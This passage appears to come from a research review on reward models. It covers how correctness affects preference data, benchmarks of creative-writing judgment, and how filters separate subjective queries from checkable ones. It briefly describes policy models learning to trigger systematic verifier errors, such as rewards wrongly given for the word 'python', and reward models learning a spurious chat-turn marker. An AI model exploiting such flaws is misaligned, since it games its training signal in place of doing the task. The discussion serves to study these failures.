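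This matters for mixed data because a reward model may fail to use correctness even when it has the knowledge to check it. Choices that depended on correctness would then look like noise or like a preference for style, as in the calculation. *S2J* (short for "solve-to-judge") addresses this by having the model solve the problem before it judges, with half the reward based on the quality of its solution and half on whether its verdict is right. Where the request has no answer key, a separate scalar reward model scores the solution. The share of solvable problems that the model misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1%.

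Sun and colleagues then varied the training data, adding one source at a time, and tested the results on both halves of PPE.

| Training data | Accuracy on correctness | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics and knowledge questions | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| Both of these and human preferences from HelpSteer3 | 65.5% | 64.3% |

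Training on mathematics alone made the model better at finding correct answers but worse at predicting people's votes. Adding human preference data raised its accuracy on votes above the original level and also made it better at finding correct answers. The tests used at most 512 examples from any subset, so changes of two or three points could be chance, but the rise from 54.7% to 64.3% on human votes is too large to be.

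Mathematics data preserved general preferences in the forum experiment but harmed them in *S2J*, most likely because the labels differed. On the forum, people voted for the answers they liked. In *S2J*, the labels separated correct solutions from incorrect ones and didn't favor clear explanations over muddled ones. The experiments also used different kinds of reward model and different amounts of data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. If the labels are the main reason, the subject of a question is a poor guide to whether it belongs in a preference dataset, and a filter that removes all mathematics would discard useful human votes along with the pairs based on correctness.

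### Predicting preferences when correctness is equal

The opposite test holds correctness constant and checks whether existing reward models can predict the preferences that remain. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench for this test in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres, from fiction and poetry to advertising copy and product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the responses. Screening removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual problems or ignoring the request, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for confounding differences such as length.

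Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, hardly better than guessing. The researchers conclude that current methods mostly teach reward models to detect errors. Their abstract reports 81.8% for generative reward models, but the full results are less clear-cut.

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
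| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Only one model reached 81.8%, and in only one language. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, and in English the better of them only matched RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) later reported just 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the benchmark, 22 points lower. Its figure for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, 57.4%, is within a point of that model's original English result. The best model in that comparison reached 63.2%.

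The scalar average has problems too. AceMath-7B was built to judge mathematics, so its low score on creative writing is weak evidence about general-purpose reward models. Its English results also match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres and differ by only one point in the eighth. Two models of different sizes and origins are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out AceMath-7B raises the average only to 53.6%. The average also obscures the 62.6% that RM-Mistral-7B reached, a real success given that guessing on 1,200 pairs would rarely exceed 53%.

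The preferred and rejected responses aren't well matched for length either. In English, preferred responses averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. If anything, this makes the low scores more surprising, since a model that had learned elsewhere to favour longer responses should have had some advantage here.

Newer, more capable language models haven't closed the gap. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several as judges on a sample from WritingPreferenceBench. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 53% of the time, Kimi-K2.6 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58% and GLM-5.1 59%. The best result was 64%, from the much smaller Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.2 was also unstable. When the order of the two responses was reversed, it still chose the one in the same position on 46% of the pairs. The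 same judges were much better at deciding whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the correct answer if they had the answer key. Their average accuracy was 82% with the key and 55% without it, but a short story has no comparable key.

WritingPreferenceBench gives good evidence that reward models trained on broad data are weak judges of creative writing, but it doesn't show that checkable data made them weak. They might have seen too little creative writing in training, or learned from annotators with different tastes. Showing that the mixture is the cause would require a comparison with a model trained on the same subjective pairs without the checkable ones, which the benchmark doesn't include.

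### Should the two kinds of data be separated?

Results from broader benchmarks mostly favour keeping varied data together. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The benchmark bases its labels on accuracy instead of preference because preferences differ between people.

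The ties domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A strong preference for "red" over "green" therefore counts against the model. But for a poem, a large difference between two acceptable responses might be what a developer wants the model to learn.

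Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two collections of preference data. One improved factuality, and the other helped more with safety and staying on topic. For every starting model they tried, training on both collections gave a better average score than training on either alone. For mathematics, the choice of starting model mattered far more than the data. Some reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama. This again suggests that a reward model's ability to judge correctness comes largely from the language model it is built on. But both collections cover many kinds of request, so the experiment doesn't compare subjective data with checkable data.

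*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides stronger evidence for training on broad data. Its scalar reward models, trained on one large and varied collection, lead on benchmarks of both human preference and correctness. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter version outscores a 70-billion-parameter model on most of these benchmarks. If mixing the data caused serious interference, gains on one kind of task should have reduced accuracy on the other.

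But high scores on correctness don't guarantee a similar lead on subjective requests. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* compared seven reward models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. On the paper's own test of everyday subjective requests, all seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, and two models 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 did almost equally well. The top model on both tests was from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which suggests that its broad training didn't hurt it. The range on the subjective test may also be narrow because people agree with each other on only 70% to 80% of such choices, which limits how accurate a model can be.

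To settle the question, researchers could train one reward model on subjective data and another on the same data plus checkable pairs, then compare them on subjective requests. Sun and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but they always started from the checkable data and never trained on the HelpSteer3 preferences alone. The more recent *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained models only on creative writing and didn't systematically test mathematics or code, so it can't supply the other half of the comparison.

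Until someone runs that experiment, the case for separation depends on what the data are for. A researcher who wants to know how much people value formatting needs an accurate estimate, and would be misled by one that shifts from 0.5 to 0.09 or 0.86. Filtering is one way to avoid this. Another is to keep the discordant pairs and include correctness as a variable in the statistical model, so that it estimates the effects of formatting and correctness together.

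Developers who only need good rankings have less reason to filter out human votes on mathematics, because those votes seem to contain much the same preferences as votes on other subjects. The larger risk for them is a training set dominated by answer-key labels. Instead of splitting the data, a developer can vary how the model judges. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) trains a generative reward model to consider a broad range of qualities on preference tasks and to reason in depth on correctness tasks. This still requires distinguishing the two kinds of request, as does any filter.

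## How are subjective queries separated from checkable ones?

Preference datasets and chat logs contain too many requests to sort by hand, so researchers usually have a language model sort them using written instructions. This subjectivity filter keeps the subjective queries and removes the checkable ones. The instructions have to cover borderline requests, such as explaining photosynthesis or designing a database, and research groups have classified these differently.

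### Four levels and one deciding question

Two studies of preference data took their filter from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of which values, such as transparency or professionalism, the chat model Claude expresses in ordinary use. A model has little reason to express values when asked for the capital of France, so the researchers first removed conversations of that kind. For privacy reasons, no person read the conversations, and a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated each transcript on a four-level scale.

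| Level | What the answer depends on | Examples from the instructions | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, purely objective | Established facts | Capital of France; compound interest on $1,000; whether HTML markup is valid | No |
| 2, mostly objective | Established knowledge, with some choice in how to present it | "Debug this function"; how photosynthesis works; symptoms of diabetes | No |
| 3, mostly subjective | General principles applied to one person's situation | "How should I architect this application?"; a two-week Italy itinerary; a marketing strategy | Yes |
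| 4, purely subjective | Personal preferences or values | Which programming language to learn first; whether to become a vegetarian | Yes |

The model first had to answer the question "Can the response be verified against definitive standards?" A yes meant level 1 or 2, and a no meant level 3 or 4. Another question, whether presenting the information took any judgment, separated level 1 from level 2. Since Huang and colleagues kept both levels 3 and 4, only the first question affected which conversations stayed in the data.

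Programming requests can be checkable or subjective. "Debug this function" is level 2 because the repaired function has to work, even though several repairs would do. "How should I architect this application?" is level 3 because a good design depends on what the user needs. A filter that removed all requests about code would therefore remove subjective requests as well as checkable ones.

Some of the instructions are harder to reconcile. Level 1 requires that the same answer be valid for any user, yet one of its examples is whether the user needs a visa for Japan, which depends on citizenship. The example makes sense if only the standard has to be the same for everyone, as the visa rules are. Open scientific questions fit less well. Whether life exists on other planets counts as subjective under the deciding question, because nobody can yet verify an answer. But the instructions define levels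 3 and 4 as questions whose answers depend on someone's circumstances or values, and this answer doesn't.

The examples for those two levels are all requests for advice or plans, but creative writing also counts as subjective because no standard can prove a poem wrong. Huang and colleagues also ran a few public conversations through the filter as illustrations. The filter classified a conversation about shortening product titles for an online shop as subjective, along with one about whether Islamic law forbids currency trading.

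A long conversation can change level. One that opens with the user asking what the capital of France is starts at level 1, but it moves to level 2 if the user then asks why Paris became the capital. It stays at level 1 if the user asks only factual follow-up questions.

The filter kept 308,210 of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, or 44.0%. It kept 42.8% of the 1.5 million conversations in a second sample, and 43.1% of 700,000 conversations with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The share was 62.1% for the older Claude 3 Opus, but that sample had only 14,841 conversations. People who stayed with the older model probably used it for different things. The other three shares are close enough to suggest that the filter behaves consistently from week to week, though not that it classifies conversations correctly.

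### How far to trust the 97.8%

Six reviewers checked the filter on 90 conversations. It had put 88 of them (97.8%) on the correct side of the cutoff and given 85 (94.4%) the correct level, so three of the five mistakes about level did not affect what the filter kept. The main text of *Values in the Wild* gives 94% as the accuracy for telling subjective conversations from objective ones, but this appears to be the figure for the harder task of assigning the exact level.

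The test covered only 90 conversations. The filter classified 88 correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 99%. Two errors are too few to show whether it is more likely to keep checkable conversations in the subjective set or to drop subjective ones.

The reviewers couldn't read the private conversations, so they used ones that users had submitted as feedback. People may submit a conversation because something in it went unusually well or badly, so this sample may not contain the usual share of borderline cases. The reviewers were also checking labels that the filter had already produced, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at it independently.

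Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often two reviewers would agree, which they list as a limitation. This matters most at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The instructions classify a request for a financial report as level 2, but if two careful reviewers would often disagree about whether it is level 2 or level 3, then part of the 97.8% reflects who reviewed which conversation.

### From conversations to preference pairs

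Movva and colleagues reused these instructions on seven preference datasets, ranging from LMArena votes to Reddit comments, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had two reasons to separate subjective queries from checkable ones. One was the usual worry that correctness may dominate people's choices. The other was specific to their method, which compares responses using text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. An embedding probably doesn't record whether an answer is right, so the method can't detect a preference for correct answers.

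A preference pair contains two responses, and so two possible conversations, and Movva and colleagues had the model classify both. Their appendix says they removed a pair when both responses "are marked as subjective", but "subjective" is almost certainly a slip for "objective". The rule as written would delete the data they wanted, including most of the travel tips and life advice they go on to analyse. With the correction, a pair stays in the data if either conversation looks subjective, which matches their stated policy of erring towards inclusion.

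The two-label rule makes the filter lose fewer subjective pairs but let in more checkable ones. Suppose the model mislabels 5% of conversations of either kind, and its errors on the two responses are independent. The filter loses a subjective pair only if both labels are wrong, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. It lets in a checkable pair if at least one label is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of the time. In practice, the two conversations share a prompt, so the errors would often coincide and both rates would be closer to 5%.

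The accuracy that Huang and colleagues measured doesn't carry over to this use, because both the model and the material were different. Their instructions describe the transcript as a conversation between Claude and a user, whereas both "responses" in the Reddit data are comments that people wrote under a post. In describing their preprocessing, Movva and colleagues report neither the filter's accuracy nor the number of pairs it removed.

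*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compares the preferences of LLM judges with those of people. It replaces the four levels with one yes-or-no question, whether the assistant's reply requires a subjective judgment. The answer is yes for requests that invite opinions, preferences, creative writing, advice or other interpretation that depends on context. It is no for definitions, calculations, technical explanations and factual information. In unclear cases, the model had to consider what type of answer would best satisfy the user.

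This version explicitly mentions creative writing, which the examples in the original don't, but it gives less guidance on technical advice. For example, "How should I architect this application?" asks for advice, which counts as subjective, and probably also for a technical explanation, which doesn't. The four-level instructions include an example that settles this case, but the shorter ones cover it only through the rule for unclear cases.

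Wedgwood and colleagues kept only the first turn of each conversation, so they did not have to give one label to a discussion that drifts from facts to opinions. They applied the filter to three datasets that Movva and colleagues had also used, removed duplicate prompts and text in other languages, and ended with 27,734 comparisons. They report no human check of the filter.

Wedgwood and colleagues argue for filtering more strongly than Movva and colleagues, who wrote only that correctness "may" dominate. They say it will be the main criterion wherever a prompt requires an objectively correct answer. The LMArena mathematics votes that Jung and colleagues analysed don't support this claim, because most of those pairs weren't discordant.

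### Selecting by tags

Some datasets come with labels that can be used to select subjective queries. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* uses an LMArena release of about 100,000 votes with tagged prompts. The researchers took every comparison tagged "creativity" or "real-world" but not "technical-accuracy". They then removed text in other languages and votes that marked both responses as bad, which left 10,794 comparisons, about a tenth of the release.

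Selecting by tags takes almost no effort and anyone can repeat it exactly, but nobody designed the tags to separate subjective queries from checkable ones. A question about whether a traveller needs a visa has a factual answer, yet it could easily lack the technical tag and be selected as subjective. The selection can also lose subjective queries, since a request for advice on structuring an application might well have the tag.

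Two annotators looked at 50 of the selected comparisons and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them. The researchers took this as support for the idea that subjective requests allow several good answers. It is only weak evidence that the selection worked, because both responses are often acceptable on checkable questions too, as they are in most of the LMArena mathematics pairs.

### Counting the valid answers

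Another test is whether a query has one good answer or several. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used it to build Infinity-Chat, a dataset for studying how much different language models' answers resemble each other, because the study needed queries that left room for different answers.

They started from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and chat models. Simple rules came first. A query had to be in English, free of toxic content, addressed to a GPT-4 model and between 15 and 200 characters long. That left 37,426 queries. GPT-4o then made three decisions about each one:

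- whether it sought meaningful information, which excludes gibberish
- whether it was a greeting or a question about the model itself
- whether it had a single best response or several different, equally valid ones

Examples in the instructions include a misspelled request for the square root of 64, which has a single answer, and a request for ideas to improve communication at work, which has several. GPT-4o also corrected spelling and rewrote unclear queries. These changes do no harm when researchers collect new responses to the revised queries, as Jiang and colleagues did, but they would be a problem in an existing preference dataset, where the responses and votes are based on the original wording.

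The result was 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones. The remaining 2,539 were presumably greetings, questions about the model and gibberish. Three quarters of the classified queries were open-ended, compared with the 44% of Claude conversations that Huang and colleagues kept. The length limit may explain part of the difference, since it excludes most requests with pasted code or documents.

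Counting valid responses also separates queries differently from the four-level filter. Jiang and colleagues report that 23.6% of their open-ended queries ask for an explanation of a concept, and these count as open-ended because an explanation can take many valid forms. Huang and colleagues put explanations of established facts at level 2 and removed them. Another of the open-ended queries is whether intelligence and compassion are correlated in humans, which a psychologist could try to answer with data. Jiang and colleagues count "well-scoped writing tasks" as closed-ended, which might include a request to shorten a product title. The four-level filter kept one such request.

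Infinity-Chat had a more careful human check than the other subjectivity filters. Three people, from a pool of 86 recruited online, judged each of 100 queries from the open-ended set. At least two of the three considered the query open-ended in 89 cases, and at least one did in all 100. If the sample is typical, about 2,900 of the set's 26,070 queries would not get a majority. The check doesn't measure how many open-ended queries the filter missed, because nobody reviewed the 8,817 queries that GPT-4o had classified as closed-ended.

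The same people estimated how many reasonable answers each query had. About 19% of their estimates were "fewer than 3" and 35% were "more than 20". They often disagreed about the same query. For one query, one person chose "fewer than 3" and the other two chose "more than 20". This disagreement suggests that measuring reviewer agreement would have been valuable for the four-level filter too. The people in this study judged short, single queries, while the Claude transcripts are longer and more varied.

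### Filters that keep only checkable questions

Developers who train with verifiable rewards instead want questions that a program can check, because a question it can't check produces a false reward. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from ByteDance, divides the whole reinforcement learning dataset into verifiable and non-verifiable parts. The verifiable part contains science and mathematics questions with answers, coding problems with unit tests, and logic puzzles. The non-verifiable part contains everything without a definitive answer.

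*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed rules for selecting checkable problems. The team collected 643,374 mathematics problems from public datasets and kept those that met three conditions. The problem had to have one correct answer, a model had to be unlikely to guess it, and the answer had to be a number or formula that a program could compare with the reference. The paper calls problems that meet the second condition "open-ended", meaning only that they aren't multiple-choice or yes-or-no. In Infinity-Chat, which Albalak also worked on, the term means nearly the opposite.

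The researchers combined two filters for each unwanted type of problem. The first was a text search. For multiple-choice questions, it looked for the letters A to D or the numbers 1 to 4 in order, after deleting phrases such as "rectangle ABCD" that would cause false matches. For proofs, it looked for "prove that" or "a proof". The second filter was a prompt for the language model Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers ran the prompt, read 100 problems the model had flagged and 100 it hadn't, added the difficult mistakes to the prompt as examples, and ran it again. They stopped when the filter caught over 98% of the unwanted problems, which took five to eight rounds.

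These filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 problems with several parts and 40,509 proofs, with some overlap. Another step tested whether the reference answers were plausible. For most sources, Llama models attempted each problem dozens of times, and the researchers discarded problems for which no attempt matched the reference answer. They acknowledge that this also removes problems that are merely too hard for the models.

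Just under a third of the original problems remained after all the steps. Albalak and colleagues then recovered 47,010 of the multiple-choice questions by having a larger model rewrite them without the options, which brought the total to 251,122 problems. They describe the filters as stricter than necessary, because they preferred losing good problems to keeping bad ones. Movva and colleagues instead erred towards inclusion.

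*Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) draws the line differently. It treats a question as checkable if it is multiple-choice, a calculation, or anything else that a short program can check. It identifies these questions with a small trained classifier instead of a prompted model. The classifier has an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged questions that are checkable with the share of checkable questions that are flagged. The rationale for the filter is that an exact reward on fewer tasks is better than a noisy reward that gives credit for similar wording rather than correctness.

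Whether a question counts as checkable can also depend on the information the model is given. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for questions about images, uses a language model to check each question for five faults, including being ambiguous, impossible to verify, or more precise than the image allows. For example, a photograph may not show a person's citizenship, even though citizenship is a fact. The recipe therefore removes questions that need outside knowledge, except in a category meant to test such knowledge.

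The quality of the recorded answers matters too. *General-Reasoner* (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out about a million questions from web pages, all with short, clearly verifiable answers. It then compared eight attempted solutions to each question with the recorded answer. It dropped questions where all eight failed, as probably ambiguous or garbled, and those where all eight succeeded, as too easy. *Seed1.5-Thinking* has human experts check a recorded answer when strong models agree with each other but not with it.

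Questions that fail these filters are not necessarily subjective. Albalak and colleagues removed tens of thousands of proofs because they had no quick way to check one written in ordinary language, but a proof's validity isn't a matter of taste. A request to explain opportunity cost fails both kinds of filter because it has no short answer for a program to compare and is too factual to count as subjective by the standard that Huang and colleagues applied to photosynthesis.

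### The prompt, the conversation or the response

| Filter | What it reads | What it keeps | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Whole conversation | Conversations whose responses no definitive standard can verify | 97.8% of 90 on the correct side |
| Movva and colleagues | Conversation with each of two responses | Pairs in which at least one conversation looks subjective | None given |
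| Wedgwood and colleagues | First exchange | Requests that need a subjective judgment | None given |
| *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* | Tags on the prompt | Creative or real-world requests without technical accuracy | Both responses acceptable in over 92% of 50 pairs |
| Jiang and colleagues | Prompt alone | Queries with several equally valid responses | 89 of 100 kept queries judged open-ended |
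| Albalak and colleagues | Problem and reference solution | Problems with one answer that a program can compare | Repeated checks until filters caught over 98% of unwanted types |

A filter that reads only the prompt can run before any response exists, and it gives both responses in a pair the same label. It works well for the short, single queries in Infinity-Chat. It would be unreliable for the third message in a conversation if that message were "make it shorter", because the meaning depends on the earlier text.

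Reading the whole conversation supplies that context, but the label then applies to the whole conversation. If a user spends ten messages fixing a program and then asks whether to change careers, one label has to cover both, even if the recorded preference concerns only the last reply. The label can also depend on how the model answered. When the user asks the question about a visa for Japan, one response might state the rule and another might also suggest an itinerary. The conversation with the first response is level 1, while the one with the second could reach level 3. Under Movva and colleagues' rule, the pair would stay in the data.

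None of the subjectivity filters compares the two responses to find the discordant pairs, in which only one answer is correct. Marking both answers, as Jung and colleagues did for mathematics, would find them, but it requires a judge that can solve the problem. A filter that looks only at the type of query doesn't need such a judge. However, on the mathematics votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, it would remove more than three pairs that correctness couldn't have decided for every one that it could.

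## What does it cost to keep too much or drop too much?

A subjectivity filter can over-include, by keeping checkable queries in the subjective set, or under-include, by dropping subjective queries from it. A stricter filter reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion. The best balance depends on what the data are for, because a mistake that barely affects a study of preferences can produce false rewards in training with a verifier.

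### Counting the errors

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, 440 subjective and 560 checkable, matching the 44% subjective share that Huang and colleagues found in Claude conversations. Each pair contains two conversations, one with each response. A language model labels each conversation as subjective or checkable and gets 5% of them wrong. A lenient rule, like the one Movva and colleagues used, drops a pair only if both conversations are labeled checkable, while a strict rule drops it if either one is.

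If errors are independent, both labels are wrong for 0.25% of pairs and at least one is wrong for 9.75%, as calculated earlier. The lenient rule then loses about one subjective pair but keeps 55 checkable ones, which make up 11% of the resulting set. The strict rule loses 43 subjective pairs and keeps only one or two checkable ones, which make up 0.35% of the set.

The errors will often coincide because the two conversations share a prompt. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured a similar effect in verifiers. A small Qwen model answered each of 24,998 mathematics prompts eight times, and the verifier's errors on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53. Eight verdicts therefore carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may arise because some prompts are harder than others, but the two conversations in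 a preference pair also share their prompt's difficulty.

With an error rate p and a correlation r, the chance that both labels are wrong is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

For p = 0.05 and r = 0.53, the chance that both labels are wrong rises from 0.25% to 2.8%, and the chance that at least one is wrong falls from 9.75% to 7.2%.

| Errors within a pair | Rule | Subjective pairs lost | Checkable pairs kept | Checkable share of kept pairs | Subjective share of dropped pairs |
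|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Lenient | 1 | 55 | 11% | 0.2% |
| Independent | Strict | 43 | 1 | 0.35% | 7.1% |
| Correlation of 0.53 | Lenient | 12 | 41 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Correlation of 0.53 | Strict | 32 | 15 | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Always the same | Either | 22 | 28 | 6.3% | 4.0% |

The choice of rule matters less as the errors coincide more. The correlation of 0.53 comes from a different task, so the middle rows only illustrate the size of the effect. Xin also found that the correlation varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for those with square roots.

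The makeup of the filtered set also depends on the mix of queries. If only 100 of 1,000 pairs in a log of programming chats are subjective, the lenient rule with independent errors would keep 88 checkable pairs, nearly half of the filtered set.

### What the errors cost in each use

The 55 checkable pairs would bias a study of preferences only slightly. If they resemble the LMArena mathematics votes, only 23% of them are discordant, which is about 13 pairs in a set of 494. Under the assumptions of the earlier formatting example, they would shift the estimated effect from its true value of 0.5 to between 0.49 and 0.51. With no filter, the estimate would fall between 0.45 and 0.54. The strict rule would remove the last 0.01 of error but lose 42 more subjective pairs. Losing them at random would widen the margin of error by only about 5%, but the losses are unlikely to be random, and a study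 that has lost most of its health questions can't measure what people want from health advice.

The harm to a reward model from keeping too many checkable pairs depends on who or what labelled them. Human votes on mathematics seem fairly harmless, but training on answer keys alone made a model worse at predicting votes. Checkable pairs can also be badly constructed. *RM-R1* (2025), which introduced a family of generative reward models, left out about 30% of a popular preference collection, mostly mathematics and code, to avoid spurious correlations. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that the rejected responses in that part contained a marker that opens a chat turn, while the preferred ones didn't. A reward model could have learned to look for the marker instead of the error. *RM-R1* still used 18,000 other pairs on code and mathematics, so it excluded these pairs because of how they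 were built rather than their subject.

Dropping too much data narrows the range of examples a reward model learns from. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compared reward models trained on different mixtures of counselling data and general preferences from HelpSteer2. An even split gave the best average accuracy across a counselling test and a general one. *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, was used to train chat models directly on preference pairs. Training on one domain, such as role-play or mathematics, worked less well than training on a combination, and some domains on their own made the model worse overall. Both results suggest that variety helps, but neither experiment removed only the checkable queries.

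In a training set for a verifier, the opposite mistake is worse. Keeping too many queries in the subjective set removes some usable questions from the verifier's set, but a developer can usually replace them. Dropping too many can leave a subjective query for a program to mark. If the query is whether to become a vegetarian and the recorded answer is "yes", the verifier will reward one opinion and reject every thoughtful answer that reaches another. If errors are independent and a developer reused the dropped pairs, 7.1% of those dropped by the strict rule would be subjective, compared with 0.2% of those dropped by the lenient rule.

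The damage from such rewards depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cover, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

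*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) points out that the more reassuring findings assume random errors. A policy model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. In one of the paper's arithmetic experiments, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

The vegetarian question falls between these cases. Its reward is wrong in the same way every time, but saying "yes" won't earn reward on an arithmetic problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, errors tied to particular questions tend to lower accuracy gradually or have only a limited effect.

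*DeepVision-103K* (2026), a dataset of mathematics problems with images, gives a rough idea of the harm from keeping too much. Its developers discarded 22,000 of 99,000 problems because the text was garbled, the image didn't match or the recorded answer disagreed with a strong model's. Training without this filter lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 67.9% on mathematics tests and from 70.9% to 69.6% on general ones, but the model still did better than before training. The discarded problems were faulty rather than subjective, but the result suggests that a few percent of misplaced queries would slow training more than ruin it, provided the model can't find a trick that works across them.

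### Which topics a strict filter loses first

No cutoff can separate facts from taste completely, because many requests involve both. A good two-week itinerary for Italy depends on the traveller, but its train times are either right or wrong. Two functions can both work while one is much easier to read.

Filtering by query also fails to remove pairs in which a response contains a factual error. The itinerary request belongs in the subjective set, but one response might recommend a museum that has closed. An annotator who notices will judge the pair on correctness, and the query's label won't reflect that. This may be common, since HelpSteer3's annotators often mentioned correctness even on general requests. Removing such pairs requires checking the responses, like the screening in *Beyond Correctness*.

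Topics that mix facts with personal circumstances are most at risk. In Huang and colleagues' four-level instructions, debugging and the symptoms of diabetes fall just below the cutoff, while a workout routine for someone's goals and a plan for scaling a database fall just above it. A slightly stricter reading would move much of the health and software advice into the checkable set. If researchers kept only level 4, they would lose software design, fitness plans and marketing strategy, and much of what remained would be questions about careers, diet and where to live.

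History is at risk for a different reason, because it looks like a factual subject. Jung and colleagues examined 2,895 LMArena comparisons on history and geopolitics and found that 1,158 of them, or 40%, involved a political or historical dispute. The largest group of these, 444, asked for an evaluation of political or historical matters. A filter that treated history as checkable would drop all of these disputes, including the evidence they provide on whether people like a chat model to take sides. That evidence is already thin, because only 81 comparisons had a winner and exactly one response that took a position. That response won 54% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference.

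Contested history can also be left out of datasets for checkable tasks. *RLPR* (2025), which presents a method for training on reference answers outside mathematics, first removed history questions, along with school-level ones, to avoid content that was too simple. Its filters together cut the dataset from 231,833 questions to 77,687. If one team drops a disputed question as too factual and another drops it as too easy, neither kind of training will cover it.

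Filtering by subject is even cruder. Dropping every LMArena prompt tagged as mathematics would remove 5,262 prompts for which GPT-5.2 found no definite answer. Some of these are merely ambiguous, but others have several good answers.

### Alternatives to a hard cut

A researcher can keep the checkable pairs in which both answers are correct. If the 560 checkable pairs in the example were like the LMArena mathematics pairs, about 375 would qualify, and voters would have picked a winner in 210 of those. Adding the 375 to the 440 subjective pairs would nearly double the data. This method needs a judge that can mark the answers reliably, which even strong models can't always do. It also favours easy questions, since both models are more likely to get those right. People may want longer explanations on harder problems, and these data wouldn't show that.

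Another option is to keep every pair and add correctness to the statistical model. Movva and colleagues estimate how a feature such as formatting affects choices with a logistic regression that controls for the difference in length. A term for correctness would extend it to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b × feature + g × length + k × correctness)

Here σ is the logistic function, and "feature" and "length" are the differences between the two responses. "Correctness" is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct and 0 otherwise. The coefficient k captures the effect of correctness on people's choices, so b measures the feature's own effect. Mistakes in marking responses as correct or incorrect would leave some of the distortion in b. The equation assumes that formatting matters equally for a proof and a poem, unless the researcher estimates a separate b for each kind of query. This approach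 suits a study of preferences better than a reward model, because using the correctness term in a reward model would require checking whether each new response is correct.

Weighting works for reward models as well. Instead of keeping or dropping a pair, a developer multiplies its training loss by w, the estimated probability that it is subjective:

loss = −w × log P(preferred response over rejected response)

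A pair with w = 0.9 then has three times the weight of one with w = 0.3. Borderline requests about software design stay in the data with less influence. The weighting helps only if the labelling model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. *CAMEL* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence from a related task. When Qwen3-14B judged which of two responses was better, its accuracy rose steadily with the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts. This held for code, mathematics and a mixed dataset, but the model was not judging whether queries were subjective.

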